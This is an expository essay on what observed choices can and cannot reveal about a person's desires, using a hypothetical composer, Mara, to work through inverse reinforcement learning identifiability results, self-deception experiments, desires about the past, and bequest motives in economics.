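Failing to identify these preferences matters little for predicting what people do in similar environments. Rolland and colleagues simulated choosers crossing a grid while being pushed by a wind whose direction they could not influence. Behaviour under four wind patterns was not enough to identify the reward, and adding more patterns did not help. But a reward inferred from those four led to the right policy under a pattern the algorithm had not seen.

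They also recovered a reward exactly despite an exogenous variable, by assuming more about the reward. In a standard model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies by chance, the rank was 552 and identification required 799. Once they assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (its output, its existing capital and its new investment), they could find the three weights. No weighted sum of these can represent a bare preference for high productivity, so the assumption excluded such a preference regardless of the data. That is sensible for a firm, but an observer who treated Mara in this way, and allowed only rewards for working and resting, would conclude that she does not care about the village only because the assumption had ruled out that preference.

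### A gift that changes the village's chances

Suppose somebody sets up a fund, and a single gift from Mara would permanently raise the village's yearly chance of survival from 0.95 to 0.96. The village's future is no longer exogenous, since it depends on whether she gives. With the gift, its survival is worth $w/(1-0.9\times0.96) = w/0.136$, or about $7.35w$, which is $0.456w$ more than the $6.90w$ it is worth without the gift.

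The fund first asks for a sum that would cost her 5, on the scale on which a year of work is worth 3, and she refuses. It then asks for a sum that would cost her 1, and she accepts. If she chooses perfectly and took each offer to be the last, her refusal shows that $0.456w$ is less than 5, so $w$ is below 10.96, and her acceptance shows that $w$ is above 2.19. An offer at 3 would also have shown whether $w$ is above or below 6.57.

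These bounds are less sharp if her choices are noisy. With $\sigma = 1$ and $w = 10$, she would accept an offer at 5 about 39 per cent of the time, so one acceptance would not show that $w$ exceeds 10.96. The bounds also assume she gives for the village's sake and gets no warm glow from giving. Even so, the observer learns more about $w$ from her two answers to a fund-raiser than from watching her work and rest all her life.

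### Tasks that give the chooser influence

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Rolland and colleagues. They consider a machine that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Part of the person's reward is the same in every task and unknown to the machine, such as a driver's wish to be courteous to pedestrians. The rest is specific to each task and known to the machine, such as the points for parking successfully. They prove that if two candidates for the unknown part lead to the same optimal policies in all possible tasks, the candidates differ only by a constant. So behaviour across all tasks would determine how much better it is for Mara if the village stands than if it is gone.

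The proof constructs a task that separates any two candidates, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, that differ by more than a constant. The task reward is $-\theta'$. A person whose unknown reward is $\theta'$ therefore gets a total of 0 in every state, so no policy is better than another. A person whose unknown reward is $\theta$ still finds some state $j$ better than some state $i$. The task lets the person in state $i$ either stay there or move to $j$ for good. Staying is optimal under $\theta'$ but not under $\theta$.

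For the village, $i$ is the state in which it is gone and $j$ is the state in which it stands, and the task lets Mara rebuild it. She will do so if $w$ is 10, but has no reason to if $w$ is 0.

An observer who could choose such tasks freely would need very few of them. Amin and colleagues give the person two options in each state, staying put or moving to a fixed reference state, and adjust the task reward until she switches from one to the other. Each demonstration halves the range in which the unknown reward can lie, for all the states at once. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations locate each of them to within a thousandth. The fund-raiser's changing price plays the same role as the task reward, and it gives the observer a unit of measurement, so only a constant remains unknown here. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* varies only the environment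 and has no task rewards, so the scale of the reward also remains unknown.

The two theorems are compatible because they cover different sets of environments. Rolland and colleagues consider any number of environments in which the variable is exogenous. Amin and colleagues consider all tasks, including those in which the chooser decides what happens to the variable, and their proof relies on such a task.

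Amin and colleagues note that an observer learns nothing in a "completely uncontrolled" environment, even if the observer can freely choose the task rewards. They describe a policy by the discounted share of time that the chooser spends in each state. If some combination of these shares is the same under every policy, no demonstration can reveal the corresponding part of the reward. Without a fund, the village is standing for 69 per cent of Mara's discounted future whether she works or rests, so no demonstration can reveal $w$.

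They also study the case where the machine cannot choose its tasks. It then makes only a limited number of serious mistakes, however long the sequence of tasks, but it may never identify the reward. A machine could therefore serve Mara faultlessly for decades without learning whether she cares about the village, and then make its first serious mistake when the fund opens.

### The test of possible influence

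When a desire seems to leave no trace in behaviour, these results suggest asking whether the chooser could face any environment in which she would believe she can influence the outcome. Her choices in such an environment could in principle reveal the desire, even if her actual choices never do. If she could face no such environment, the outcome is always exogenous for her, and none of her choices can show that she cares about it for its own sake.

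The test covers possible environments because actual ones vary by accident. Mara's wish for the village to survive passes because somebody could set up a fund, even when nobody has. A past fact, such as whether her father forgave her, is a less clear case, since it behaves like an exogenous variable that never changes. The test includes the words "by her own lights" because people act on the influence they think they have.

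Even a small influence on the outcome passes the test, such as a gift that adds one percentage point to a village's chances of being rebuilt. But the smaller the influence, the more choices the observer has to see. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study this problem for competing firms. An observer can work out how a rival's presence affects a firm's profits by comparing markets where the rival behaves differently. If the rival enters with probability 0.500 in one market, 0.501 in another and 0.502 in a third, these differences can satisfy the rank condition for identifying the effect and still be nearly useless for estimating it. In the simplest case, one-tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data for the same precision.

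By the same arithmetic, a gift that raised the village's chances by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $0.043w$ to Mara instead of $0.456w$. An observer would need to see roughly a hundred times as many decisions to estimate $w$ as precisely as before.

Liu and Lin use data on American Airlines and Southwest to show how severe this problem can be. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the cases where both airlines appeared on a route, so its behaviour hardly varied. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest had a range of plausible values about six times as wide as the whole range of American's observed behaviour. Many people have even less influence on distant outcomes. A desire can therefore pass the test easily and still be impossible to infer from any realistic amount of observation.

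### When such a desire can affect choices

The theorem assumes that the value of the exogenous variable is added to the value of everything else. Suppose instead that composing is worth 1 more to Mara in a year when the village stands, because she thinks of her pieces as songs for its people. With $\sigma = 1$, she would work in 88 per cent of years if she were sure it stood and in 73 per cent if she were sure it was gone. She never gets any news of it, so she weighs the two cases by their probability. Ten years after her visit, the chance that the village still stands is about 60 per cent, and she works 83 per cent of the time.

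An observer who noticed this slow decline and knew the village's chances of survival could infer that the village affects how much Mara values her work. But the decline would be the same for every value of $w$, so the observer could not tell from it whether she would want the village to survive if she never composed again. Dietterich and colleagues allow for such cases by letting $r$ depend on $x$ as well as on the action, and the theorem then applies to any part of the reward that depends on $x$ alone.

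The theorem also assumes that she cares only about the expected total. If she is averse to risk in the total, a desire for something she cannot influence may change which risks she takes with other things. Suppose she judges prospects by the expected square root of her total value, and must choose between a commission worth a certain 4 and a speculative one that is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. If she does not care about the village, the safe commission scores 2 and the speculative one 1.58, so she prefers the safe one. Now suppose she does care, the village has a 95 per cent chance of surviving a drought, and its survival would add 100 to her total. She then prefers the speculative commission, which scores 9.81 against 9.79, because a loss of 4 matters less to someone who probably has so much already.

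For such a chooser, even an added constant can change the choice. An observer can learn only a limited amount from this, though, because Mara would make the same choice if she were indifferent to the village and less afraid of risk. The observer would need to know her attitude to risk from some other source.

A chooser who dislikes variation in her total has another reason to consider the village. Dietterich and colleagues show that the variance of the total includes twice the covariance between its exogenous and endogenous parts. This covariance can depend on the policy even though the average of the exogenous part cannot. For example, Mara might prefer work that pays well in droughts because it would make up for the loss of the village.

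Mistaken beliefs about influence matter more in practice. Suppose Mara writes to a ministry every year because she thinks her letters protect the village, but nobody reads them. The letters have no effect on whether the village survives, yet her desire for its survival still affects what she does. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she enjoys writing the letters. The opposite mistake is just as misleading. If donations to a fund would help protect the village but Mara thinks the fund is a fraud, she will give nothing, however much she wants the village to survive.

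Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call "a strong identifying assumption". Without it, an observer of Mara's gift sees only the combined effect of how much she cares and how much she thinks she can do. If she believes the gift will raise the village's chances to 0.96, a $w$ of 10 makes it worth 4.56 to her. If she believes it will raise them to 0.97, a $w$ of 4.67 gives it the same value, so she would accept and refuse the same offers in both cases.

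Decision theorists have studied a similar difficulty in separating people's beliefs from their values when they choose among bets. The economist Jacques Dreze considers people for whom the worth of a prize depends on which event occurs. If they cannot influence the events, their choices among bets do not reveal the probabilities they assign to those events. He suggests using hypothetical preferences, the kind of evidence researchers collect when they ask people what they would pay to preserve a place they will never visit. If people can influence the events, their choices may reveal the probabilities uniquely, provided that their influence is varied enough.

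Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, examines a bettor who can change the likelihood of the events she bets on. He concludes that this influence is not generally enough to identify her beliefs if she cares about the events themselves. This result is a reason to treat the test of possible influence as only a necessary condition. An observer who sees Mara give to the fund still needs evidence of what she thinks the fund can do.

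## Desires about the past

Mara wants her father to have forgiven her. Whether he did was settled before any choice an observer could watch, so the model treats his forgiveness as a fixed exogenous variable.

Suppose that, if he forgave her, this is worth 10 to her each year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. She thinks it 50 per cent likely that he forgave her, so her desire adds the same 50 to the expected value of every policy. As with the village, she therefore behaves as she would if she did not care.

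The village was an easier case because somebody could set up a fund for it. No environment can let Mara influence her father's decision, because her actions affect only what comes after them. Amin and colleagues distinguish two candidate rewards with a task that lets the person move from a worse state to a better one. For Mara, that task would have to let her move from a world where her father died without forgiving her to one where he had forgiven her years before. Adding ordinary environments, such as further floods, does not help, because the rank test still falls one equation short, as it did for the village.

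Bets do not show how much Mara wants her father to have forgiven her. Suppose a solicitor holds a sealed letter that settles whether he did, and offers her a bet that wins her 4 if he forgave her and loses her 4 if he did not. If she cares only about her expected total, she should accept whenever she thinks forgiveness more likely than not, whether his forgiveness is worth 10 a year to her, nothing or minus 10. The odds she accepts reveal what she believes. If she offered to buy the letter, that would show only that she wants to know what happened.

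People do many things that seem to reveal desires about the past. They keep promises to the dead, look for signs that something turned out well, and readily say which of two pasts they would prefer.

### Promises and sacrifices

Suppose Mara promised her father that she would finish a song he had left incomplete, which would take her a year. The work itself is worth 2 to her and keeping the promise adds 4, while a year on her own music is worth 3. With $\sigma = 1$, she finishes the song with a probability of 95 per cent. Without the promise, the probability would be 27 per cent. An observer could see that the promise matters to her if they could compare her with a similar composer who had made no promise.

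The comparison shows how much better she thinks it is to keep the promise than to break it, given that she made it, but not whether she is glad she made it. She may be pleased that it comforted him, or wish she had never agreed. Adding 20 to the value of every option in worlds where she promised, or subtracting 20, leaves the 95 per cent unchanged.

Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* distinguishes present preferences about the past from past preferences about the present. A deathbed wish is a past preference about what was then the future. When Mara finishes the song, she fulfils a preference her father had while he was alive. She herself wants his song to be complete now, as she promised. That desire refers to the past, but she can still affect whether it is fulfilled.

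Kelly (2004), in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past*, defends a related kind of behaviour, letting sunk costs influence decisions. Sunk costs are costs that nobody can recover, and economists usually advise people to ignore them. According to *Redeeming sunk costs* (2020), Kelly opposes the conventional view that people often take such costs into account and are irrational to do so. He starts from the idea that the value of an action depends partly on what happens later. Years spent building a library, for example, achieve more if people eventually read the books. Because present actions affect what happens later, they can redeem past actions, making them worthwhile without causing any earlier event.

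People can have desires about the past for someone else's sake. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes Kelly's example of people who made significant sacrifices for something valuable, and whose sacrifices one might prefer "not be in vain". Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) notes that Kelly is defending not so much honouring sunk costs, strictly speaking, as actions that people usually describe that way. Kauppinen draws this distinction explicitly in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*. He agrees that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that a past investment is not a sunk cost while we can still change what it contributes to our lives as people who pursue goals over time.

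An observer may find it hard to tell whether a choice reflects a desire about the past or an error. Suppose Mara has half finished a symphony that her father sold his house to fund. She can spend this year finishing it, which is worth 3 to her apart from its history, or take a commission worth 4. She finishes the symphony. One observer infers that saving her father's sacrifice from waste is worth at least 1 to her. Another infers that she prefers the commission but mistakenly favours whatever has already cost the most. Both explanations fit her choice, which is the ambiguity between planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

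Doody (2019) suggests another motive for continuing a project. People who depend on others have reason to care how their behaviour looks over time, and abandoning a project can reveal that an earlier decision turned out badly. Seeing how someone acts in new circumstances could help an observer distinguish these explanations.

| Why Mara finishes the symphony | If another composer would finish it equally well | If nobody else knows what her father paid |
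|---|---|---|
| She wants his sacrifice not to be wasted | She takes the commission | She finishes it |
| She makes the sunk-cost error | She finishes it | She finishes it |
| She wants to hide a decision that turned out badly | She finishes it | She takes the commission |

The predictions in the first row depend on what Mara wants. Callahan (2013), in *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs*, discusses Elizabeth Anderson's example of a couple who spent their lives building a family restaurant. They refuse to sell it to a chain because they do not want their life stories to end with them selling out. Nobody else could continue the restaurant for them in the sense they care about. If Mara wanted to redeem her father's sacrifice herself, she would refuse the other composer's help, and the table would no longer distinguish her from someone making the sunk-cost error.

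Another possibility is that Mara finishes expensive projects because the habit helps her keep to her plans, not because she is particularly concerned about her father's sacrifice. The Prindle Institute (2022) points out that someone who knows she honours sunk costs can buy a concert ticket on Friday to make sure she goes on Saturday.

Even if an observer ruled out these alternatives, part of her desire would remain unknown. Suppose the observer knows that redeeming the sacrifice is worth 2 more to her than wasting it. If a past in which her father kept his house is worth 0, a redeemed sacrifice might be worth 2 and a wasted one 0. Or they might be worth −8 and −10, in which case she wishes he had never sold the house. She finishes the symphony in both cases, because she can choose only whether to redeem the sacrifice, not whether he made it.

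### Acting to get good news

People sometimes act to get evidence that a settled matter is as they want it to be. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water until they could no longer tolerate it. The researchers then falsely told them that people are born with one of two types of heart, that one type leads to a shorter life, and that exercise affects cold tolerance differently depending on the type. They told one group that a healthy heart increases tolerance after exercise, and the other group that it decreases tolerance.

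The students exercised for about a minute and repeated the test. Those who thought longer tolerance was good news kept their arms in the water about 12 seconds longer on average than before. Those who thought shorter tolerance was good news took them out about 8 seconds sooner. Most denied trying to influence the result. According to the Stanford University News Service, the few who admitted it had less confidence in the diagnosis.

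A desire to seem healthy to the researchers might explain why the second group took their arms out sooner, but a desire to seem tough cannot. If the students acted to get good news about their hearts, though, an observer could infer different desires from their behaviour depending on how he or she thinks the students evaluate their options.

A causal chooser evaluates an action by what it would bring about. Keeping an arm in the water brings pain but does not improve the heart, so the desire for a healthy heart adds the same amount to every option. An evidential chooser evaluates an action by how likely each state of the world is, given that she performs it. If $x$ is a past fact with value $g(x)$, and $r(a)$ is the rest of the value of action $a$, the two evaluations are

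$$V_{\text{causal}}(a)=r(a)+\sum_x p(x)\,g(x),\qquad V_{\text{evidential}}(a)=r(a)+\sum_x p(x\mid a)\,g(x).$$

The sum in the causal formula is the same for every action, but the sum in the evidential formula can vary with the action. Under the evidential formula, a desire about the past can therefore affect choices even if the chooser knows she cannot change the past.

Suppose Mara reads that people whose parents forgave them are more likely to tend their parents' graves. She thinks it 52 per cent likely that her father forgave her if she tends his grave, and 50 per cent likely if she does not. She values his having forgiven her at 100 and tending the grave itself at −1. If she is an evidential chooser, she counts the higher probability of forgiveness as a gain of 2, which outweighs the loss of 1, so she tends the grave. If she is a causal chooser, she counts no gain and does not tend it,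 because tending it cannot change whether he forgave her.

Suppose an observer sees her tend the grave. If the observer assumes she is an evidential chooser with no other motive, they can infer that forgiveness is worth at least 50 to her in total, or 5 a year. If they assume she is a causal chooser, they can infer that tending the grave is worth at least 1 to her for some other reason, but nothing about how much she values forgiveness.

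A chooser can also reason causally and want the good news itself. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, propose a model in which people are uncertain about some characteristic $\theta$ of their own, such as generosity, and learn about it from their choices:

$$\text{total utility}=u(a,\theta)+\lambda\sum_{\theta'}V(\theta')\big(f(\theta'\mid a)-f(\theta')\big).$$

The first term is the value of the action's outcome. In the second, $f(\theta')$ is the probability the person gives each value of the characteristic before acting, and $f(\theta'\mid a)$ is the probability she gives it afterwards. $V(\theta')$ is the pleasure or pain she would feel on discovering that value, and $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to such feelings. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) applies the model to the cold-water experiment, where $\theta$ is sensitivity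 to cold and $V$ is the relief or anxiety of learning it.

Apart from a constant, this formula is the evidential one with $\lambda V$ in place of $g$. A student who wants a healthy heart and a student who wants to feel reassured about her heart can therefore make the same choices. An observer could try to distinguish them by giving them a drug that makes them forget the test immediately. An evidential chooser who wanted a healthy heart would still have a reason to change her result, whereas someone who wanted lasting reassurance would not.

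Acting to get good news can also weaken the evidence that the action provides. Prelec and Bodner give the example of someone who takes a 25-cent donation as proof of her generosity. If feeling generous is worth more than 25 cents to her, she would give the money even if she didn't care about the poor, so the donation proves little. The students who admitted trying to change their results may have discounted those results for a similar reason.

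It is less clear what the students who denied trying to change their results were thinking. Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of them also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, replies that the results can be explained without this hidden belief. The students only had to want a healthy heart and believe that a change in tolerance would be evidence of one. Mele's explanation is simpler, and it means that an observer cannot assume that people know, even unconsciously, why they acted.

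Later experiments suggest that uncertainty about one's own effort makes this behaviour easier. *Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014) reports that women changed their pain tolerance to obtain good news about the future quality of their skin, while their judgments of how hard they had tried implied the opposite. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) asked people to follow a dot as fast as they could, and told them that speed indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence. People deceived themselves only when the feedback about their speed was vague. To find out whether Mara acts on evidence about the past, an observer may therefore need to know how easily she can ignore her reasons for producing that evidence.

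In their other experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave 315 students one of two theories about which voters determine an election's margin of victory. Under one theory, students could take their own decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Students given this theory were more likely to say that they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both theories. Wanting reassurance about one's own health or character is a less obvious explanation here, because the decision was a sign of how other people would act rather than of a characteristic of the chooser. However, the students only reported what they would do.

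### Believing that one can affect the past

In these experiments, people may have acted as if they could influence something without really believing they could. Shafir and Tversky (1992) call this quasi-magical thinking in *Thinking through uncertainty*. A person who sincerely believes that an action can affect the past can act on that belief without evidential reasoning or self-deception.

Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) describes a chief who acts on a desire about the past. His tribe sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their bravery. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to return. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is over but he has not yet heard what happened. Dummett also imagines a father who hears that his son's ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and prays that his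 son was one of them. The father can reason that God knew in advance that he would pray and took the prayer into account.

Mara might pray for her father's forgiveness in the same way. If forgiveness is worth 100 to her and she thinks a prayer raises the probability that he forgave her from 50 to 51 per cent, the prayer is worth 1. She will pray if that outweighs the effort. An observer who knows her beliefs can learn something about how much she wants to have been forgiven, but one who doesn't may misread her prayers, as with her letters to the ministry. Her desire therefore passes the test of possible influence when judged by her own beliefs, although she has no actual influence.

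Dummett considers how one might persuade the chief that dancing after the hunt is pointless. Suppose the observers who went with the hunters return early and report that the young men were cowards. Someone could then challenge the chief to dance anyway. If he dances and the report was accurate, he has evidence against the connection between dancing and bravery. If something always prevents him from dancing after such reports, he has reason to doubt that he can dance whenever he chooses. He might instead conclude that the reports are unreliable.

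Dummett concludes that the chief cannot consistently hold three beliefs: that his dancing is correlated with the hunters' bravery, that he is free to dance or not, and that he can find out whether they were brave independently of what he intends to do. He can keep dancing for the sake of the past if he gives up the last belief.

The same restriction applies to Mara. Her belief that prayer might have influenced her father makes sense only if she cannot find out independently whether he forgave her. If a letter convinced her that he never did, she would have no reason to keep praying, but she might want him to have forgiven her as much as before. An observer could learn about her desire from her prayers only while she remained uncertain whether he had forgiven her.

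### Choosing between past and future pain

Asking people about imaginary pasts seems to reveal preferences that their actual choices cannot. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* (Phillips 2021) discusses an example from Parfit. A patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he has had an operation. Patients must have this operation without an anaesthetic, and staff then give them a drug that makes them forget the pain. A nurse tells him that he either suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today, but she needs to check which.

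Parfit says that he would be relieved to learn that he had already suffered for ten hours instead of having one hour of suffering still to come. He prefers more total pain if it is in the past. Philosophers call this preference future bias, and many consider it obviously rational. If every hour is equally painful and a past hour matters $c$ times as much to him as a future hour, his preference implies that $10c < 1$, so $c$ is below 0.1.

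The patient's choices could not have revealed this weight. Asking the nurse to check his records does not affect which operation he had, and no treatment now can remove yesterday's pain.

Phillips distinguishes a behavioural sense of preference from a mental one, much as Heathwood does for desire. Sincerely circling an answer on a questionnaire can be enough to count as having a preference in the behavioural sense. Parfit's relief suggests a preference in the mental sense, but researchers who use questionnaires directly observe only the answers.

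Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson measured a related bias in *A Wrinkle in Time* (2008). They asked people to imagine spending five hours entering data into a computer and to say how much pay would be fair. People who imagined having done the work a month ago asked for about $62 on average, while those who imagined doing it in a month asked for about $125. The gap appeared when separate groups considered past and future events, but disappeared when the same people considered both.

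These answers measure what people consider fair compensation for imagined work, not how much they would give up to change the past, and people may ask for more when they can vividly imagine doing the work. Parfit's patient compares both possibilities directly and still prefers past pain, whereas the people in this experiment valued past and future work similarly when they compared them. The results are therefore some evidence that timing affects how people value experiences, but not a direct estimate of $c$.

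Changing only the timing of an experience is also difficult. Phillips gives the example of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait for two. Some children may have taken one because they doubted that the second would arrive, not because they preferred earlier pleasure. People can similarly be more or less certain of a past experience than of a future one. Parfit avoids this difficulty by stipulating how long each operation lasts and that one of them is the patient's.

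A common explanation for future bias is that people care less about the past because they cannot change it. Phillips replies that people would also care more about unavoidable torture this afternoon than about torture that was already over. She reports that Latham and colleagues (2021) found some support for the explanation, since believing that the past is practically irrelevant contributed to the bias. But people still showed the bias when they supposed they could affect the past.

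In that experiment, people imagine having an influence that no real environment can give them. An observer could similarly ask Mara how much she would sacrifice to make sure that her father had forgiven her. Since the probability would rise from 50 to 100 per cent, she should be willing to give up as much as 50. The observer could use her answer to estimate how much she values his forgiveness, but only if the observer could trust it. She is only choosing what to tell the observer, and she can say 50 without giving up anything.

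## Desires about what happens after death

Mara will never learn whether an orchestra plays her quartet after she dies, just as she will never learn whether her father forgave her. But she can still affect the performances, because they have not happened yet. She can leave her scores to an orchestra, set up a trust to pay for concerts, name a festival as the beneficiary of her life insurance, or spend another year improving the quartet. Her desire therefore passes the test of possible influence, and an observer can learn something about its strength from what she gives up for it.

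### A model that ends at death

Many models of choice cover a fixed number of steps and assign no value to anything after the last one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use such a model, in which the chooser collects a reward at each step. Ignoring what comes after the last step is reasonable for a robot whose task ends there. If the last step is a person's death, however, the model implies that the state of the world she leaves has no value to her.

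An observer who wants to allow for posthumous desires can add a term for that world. If Mara dies in year $T$ and leaves the world in state $s_T$, her lifetime value is

$$V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^T B(s_T)\Big].$$

Here $B(s_T)$ is the value she places, while alive, on the world she leaves and what follows from it. An observer who sets $B$ to 0 assumes that she has no posthumous desires, and will need some other explanation for anything she does because of them.

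Such an explanation is always available. Suppose that in the last year of her life Mara can either rest or copy out her scores for an orchestra's library. Resting is worth 2 to her, and copying, which is tedious, is worth 1. Copying also raises the chance that the orchestra will play her quartet after her death from 10 to 50 per cent, and a performance is worth 5 to her. With her usual discount factor of 0.9, copying has the value 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 3.25 and resting has the value 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.45. If $\sigma = 1$, the probability that she copies her scores is 69 per cent.

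An observer who sets $B$ to 0 can fit this behaviour perfectly by giving copying a reward of 3.25 and resting a reward of 2.45. In general, the observer replaces the reward for the last act with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[B(s_T)\mid s,a\big].$$

The value of every action stays the same, so the behaviour does too. This is a case of potential shaping, and it replaces Mara's desire for performances with a liking for copying. If the orchestra disbands and nobody else would play the quartet, Mara copies her scores with a probability of only 27 per cent, but the observer still predicts 69 per cent.

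Some machine-learning researchers have tried to learn from data how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes from what it leads to. In a method called adversarial IRL, an algorithm learns to distinguish the chooser's behaviour from an imitation, using a score made up of a reward and a shaping potential. Kang explains that the division between the two is unique only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action has only one possible result in a given state, the states are suitably connected and well covered by the data, and the training reaches an exact solution. For Mara, the first condition would exclude from the start any pleasure she takes in copying, so the observer would be assuming that she values the result and not the act.

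### The heir's wealth or the act of giving

The same question arises when people leave money. Suppose Mara divides 100 between her own consumption $c$ and a bequest $b$ to her niece, and maximises $\ln c + 0.25 \ln b$. With logarithms, each extra unit in either use is worth less to her than the one before. At the best division, one more unit is worth the same to her in either use, so $1/c = 0.25/b$. She therefore consumes 80 and leaves 20.

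A woman who leaves money to her niece may care about how much money the niece ends up with, or she may value the act of giving, a motive economists call warm glow. If the niece has no other money, the same formula describes both motives, and they lead to the same bequest.

Suppose the niece has 10 from elsewhere. If Mara cares about her niece's wealth, she maximises $\ln c + 0.25 \ln (b+10)$, so she leaves 12 and the niece has 22. If Mara values giving, she still leaves 20, and the niece has 30. An observer who sees how the bequest changes with the niece's circumstances can therefore tell these two motives apart.

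| Circumstances | Bequest if Mara values her niece's wealth | Bequest if Mara values giving |
|---|---|---|
| The niece has nothing else | 20 | 20 |
| The niece has 10 from elsewhere | 12 | 20 |
| The state takes 10 from Mara and gives it to the niece | 10 | 18 |
| A 40 per cent estate tax, and the niece has nothing else | 20 | 20 |
| A 40 per cent estate tax, and the niece has 10 from elsewhere | 6.7 | 20 |

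The forced transfer is a particularly clear test of Mara's motive. If she cares about her niece's wealth, she cuts her bequest by the 10 that the state has already moved, and both end up with what they would have had without the transfer. If she values giving, she cuts it by only 2.

Under the logarithmic formula, an estate tax does not help the observer identify Mara's motive when the niece has no other money. With a tax of 40 per cent, the niece receives $0.6b$ from a bequest of $b$, and $\ln(0.6b)$ equals $\ln b + \ln 0.6$. The tax changes the value of every bequest by the same amount, so Mara leaves 20 whichever motive she has. If the value of extra money fell off faster than it does under the logarithm, a Mara who cared about her niece's wealth would leave more to make up for the tax.

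A simple concern for heirs' wealth does not fit some of the evidence. Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007), in *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*, cite a finding that parents do not offset a rise in their children's long-term income by giving them less during life. Sanders and Smith (2014), in *A warm glow in the after life?*, cite a finding that parents do not adjust how they divide their estates to differences in their children's incomes. But parents who care about their children's wealth may also care about treating them equally, or may not know how much each earns. An equal division is therefore weak evidence of warm glow.

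Economists' formulas can hide the distinction. Ameriks and colleagues describe a bequest motive by its strength, $\omega$, and the level of spending at which it begins, $\varphi$. In the simplest case, a person who spends $c$ on herself leaves $\omega(c-\varphi)$. When Mara's niece has nothing else, Mara's bequest fits this formula with $\omega = 0.25$ and $\varphi = 0$. When the niece has 10, it fits with $\omega = 0.25$ and $\varphi = 40$, since 0.25 × (88 − 40) = 12. But Mara would also leave 12 if she valued only giving and thought of it as a luxury for people who spend more than 40. Changes in Mara's own wealth could not distinguish these explanations, because both give the same formula unless the niece's wealth changes.

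### Saving for heirs and saving for care

Real bequests are harder to interpret than Mara's because people don't know when they will die. Many retired people spend much less than they would if they planned to use up their money. In 1981 Laurence Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers concluded from the size of bequests that people save mainly to leave bequests. Later economists pointed out that a careful person with no interest in her heirs may also die with money unspent.

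Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes described the difficulty in 2002, in a passage that Ameriks and colleagues quote. A dollar that a retired person saves today can pay for an emergency or, if there isn't one, go to her heirs. The dollar serves both purposes at once, so saving it doesn't show which she had in mind. Dynan and her colleagues assumed a weak bequest motive because more people in a large American survey gave emergencies and illness as reasons for saving than gave children and estates.

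In 1987, Michael Hurd compared otherwise similar retired households with and without children and found that they ran down their wealth at about the same pace, which suggested that bequest motives mattered little. Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton replied that having children is a poor guide to who wants to leave money. Using a method that did not rely on family status, they estimated that many households have substantial bequest motives, including some without children.

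The model that Ameriks and colleagues built in 2007 shows how far saving leaves the question open. It includes uncertainty about death by giving the person, in each year $t$, a chance $\delta_t$ of dying:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\beta^t S_t\big[(1-\delta_t)\,u(c_t)+\delta_t\,v(b_t)\big].$$

Here $S_t$ is the probability that she lives to the start of year $t$, $\beta$ is her discount factor, $u$ is the value of her consumption if she lives through the year, and $v$ is the value of her bequest if she doesn't. She may also need a nursing home, which costs about $50,000 a year. If she runs out of money, Medicaid, the American public programme for people with few assets, pays for a place that she may like much less than one she could pay for herself. The more she dislikes that prospect, the more she saves.

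A healthy 65-year-old woman with an income of $25,000 and savings of $80,000 might spend only $12,000 a year because she wants to leave a large bequest and does not mind relying on Medicaid, or because she dreads Medicaid and cares little about a bequest. At still lower spending, two women with very different bequest motives behave identically and differ only in how much of their bequests is accidental. This ambiguity mainly affects the middle class. Low spending is clearer evidence of a bequest motive among the rich, who can afford care whatever happens, and among people with very little wealth, who could not afford private care however much they saved.

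People can also spend savings on care without having saved for it. A woman who saves for her children has too much money to qualify for Medicaid, so if she falls ill, she has to spend their inheritance on a private nursing home she may not have wanted. An observer cannot infer why she saved from how the money was spent.

### Locked boxes and insurance

In an online survey, Ameriks and colleagues asked 938 older Americans, mostly retired, to imagine winning a prize and dividing it between two locked boxes, so that each dollar could serve only one purpose. Money in the first box could pay only for their own long-term care. Money in the second would go to their heirs when they died, and they could not tell the heirs about it. Because of this secrecy, respondents could not have chosen the second box just to secure their family's attention while they were alive.

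Thirty-two per cent of respondents divided the prize equally when it was $100,000, and 17 per cent did when it was $250,000. About one in eight put everything into the bequest box both times, and about as many did the same with the care box. On average, people without children put 68.5 per cent of the smaller prize towards care, and people with children put 51.5 per cent.

The survey also asked respondents to imagine that they were 85, had $200,000 and one year to live, and needed care. They could use Medicaid and leave the full $200,000, or pay $50,000 for private care and leave $150,000. Eighty-three per cent chose private care.

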